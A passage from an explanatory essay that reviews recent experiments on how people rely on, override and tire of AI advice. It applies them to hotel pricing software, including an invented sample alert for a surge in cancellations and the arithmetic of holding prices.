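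*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment published in November, had a similar result. Participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they picked out the errors. About two thirds of the overrides were mistakes, but this share is a poor measure of people's judgement unless the AI's accuracy is also known. If an AI is right 80% of the time, 80% of random overrides would be mistakes.

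Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, are more positive about general warnings. From three experiments in a medical setting, they conclude that such warnings reduce the influence of an AI's biases on people. The results may conflict less than they seem to. Relying less on a biased AI is an improvement in itself, but when an AI is usually right, a general warning also makes people rely less on good advice. The messages about odd apartments avoided this problem by lowering reliance only where the model was likely to be wrong.

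Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that presenting an AI as more confident than it is can improve the decisions people make with it. This could work because people often underuse good advice, and the exaggeration offsets their caution. The company that advised the nine small hotels may exaggerate its price changes for a similar reason. But overstated confidence would do harm during a border closure, when the advice is wrong and the manager needs to doubt it.

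Another approach is to let software handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with an online fact-checking task. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction, although showing the prediction added almost nothing once the confident cases were automated.

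In a shock, this division of labour would let the software act automatically on its most confident mistakes, including the 500-day booking. Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that distribution shift makes the rules for passing cases to a person work less well. They propose that a system switch between rules according to how uncertain it is. A hotel could also let the software act on a confident prediction only if the prediction passes separate checks of its inputs and of recent errors.

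### When warnings come too often

A manager who receives too many alerts may stop reading them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Forecasting systems can cause it because most of their alerts can be false even when the detector works as designed.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ancker and others on clinical software, in which large numbers of recommendations tired users and made them substantially less likely to accept the advice. It also cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found the output of AI tools so tiring to evaluate that they left it out of their final judgements.

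In the researchers' own experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice that was always appropriate. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of it over time, which suggests that people can tire of even good advice. An AI that gave advice on only some decisions reduced this decline. It raised acceptance among self-described experts but tended to lower it among other participants. Full-time revenue managers may therefore respond better to fewer messages, while the owner of a family hotel may prefer regular ones.

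This isn't quite a test of false alarms, because participants never learned whether the advice was right, so its errors couldn't reduce their trust. Wolczynski and colleagues also chose at random when the AI would withhold advice, so its silence carried no information about the decision. Accepting more advice was good only because the advice was sound. If a system stays quiet for weeks and then recommends a price based on an outdated forecast, an experienced manager might be too ready to accept it.

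No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have sent pricing analysts repeated false alerts and measured whether they still investigated a real one. In the apartment experiment, each person in the warning group saw only two warnings, both justified. A warning would probably have much less effect if it were the fiftieth of the year and 45 of the earlier ones had been false.

### A sample alert for a wave of cancellations

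The following alert is an invented illustration for a hotel with 200 rooms. It appears on a Tuesday at 9 a.m.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What changed | Guests cancelled 45 bookings in the past 24 hours. The average for the last eight Tuesdays was 12, and the highest was 18. Of the 45 bookings, 38 were for the next 14 nights. |
| What depends on it | Recommended prices and overbooking limits for those nights assume that 20% of guests will cancel. |
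| Until you answer | Prices and overbooking limits for those nights will stay where they were before the increase. The hotel will continue to take bookings. |
| Your estimate | How many guests do you expect on Friday? The model's forecast will appear after you answer. |
| Your choices | (a) Enter a cause and use your own estimate. (b) Mark the cancellations as a single group and resume automatic pricing. (c) "I don't know yet": keep the hold. |
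| Expiry | A change under (a) ends on Friday at 9 a.m. The hold then returns until you renew the change or resume automatic pricing. |

The alert is a message of the kind "recent forecasts have been wrong". It uses daily cancellations because they are the first outcomes hotel staff see, long before the staff know how many guests will arrive.

The description of what changed has the best experimental support. Like the apartment message, it names the unusual feature instead of giving a general caution. But the apartment experiment tested a warning about an odd combination of rooms, not one about a count compared with a baseline. The alert gives no cause because the software doesn't identify one.

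There seems to be no experimental evidence for listing the recommendations that depend on the assumption, but a manager who learns about the cancellations still needs to know which prices and limits to check. The apartment experiments are a reason to keep the list short and to put the model's workings on another screen.

The third apartment experiment gives some support for asking for the manager's estimate first. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives another reason to delay the forecast, because it found that people who see AI advice are less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice is wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to do so and more likely to override the AI, but they were still less willing to suspend judgement than people without advice. The participants could already decline to answer, so an "I don't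 know yet" button alone may not be enough. Hiding the forecast at first deals with the cause more directly.

None of these experiments tested a hold on prices, so the case for it rests on the airlines' experience in 2020 and on arithmetic. In the earlier pricing example, the hotel expects 25 bookings at €120 and loses a quarter of a booking for each €1 increase in price. If the forecast at €120 falls to 15 bookings, the software would cut the price to €90 and forecast revenue of €2,025 for the night, compared with €1,800 at the old price. If guests respond as forecast, holding the price for the whole booking period brings in 11% less than cutting it. If only five guests will come at any price, holding it brings in €600 instead of €450. A hold of a day or two affects only the bookings made in that time, so a mistake either way costs less.

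If a model overreacts to the wave, a hold on the overbooking limit stops it from accepting hundreds of extra bookings. Waiting does little harm, because a hotel that is losing guests has little use for a higher limit.

There is also no experimental evidence for the expiry date. Its purpose is to make someone review a change that would otherwise stay in place by default, as India's fare caps did for more than three months. The software shouldn't return to automatic pricing just because daily cancellations have dropped. If most guests for the next 14 nights have already cancelled, few are left to cancel, so the count will fall even though the border is still closed.
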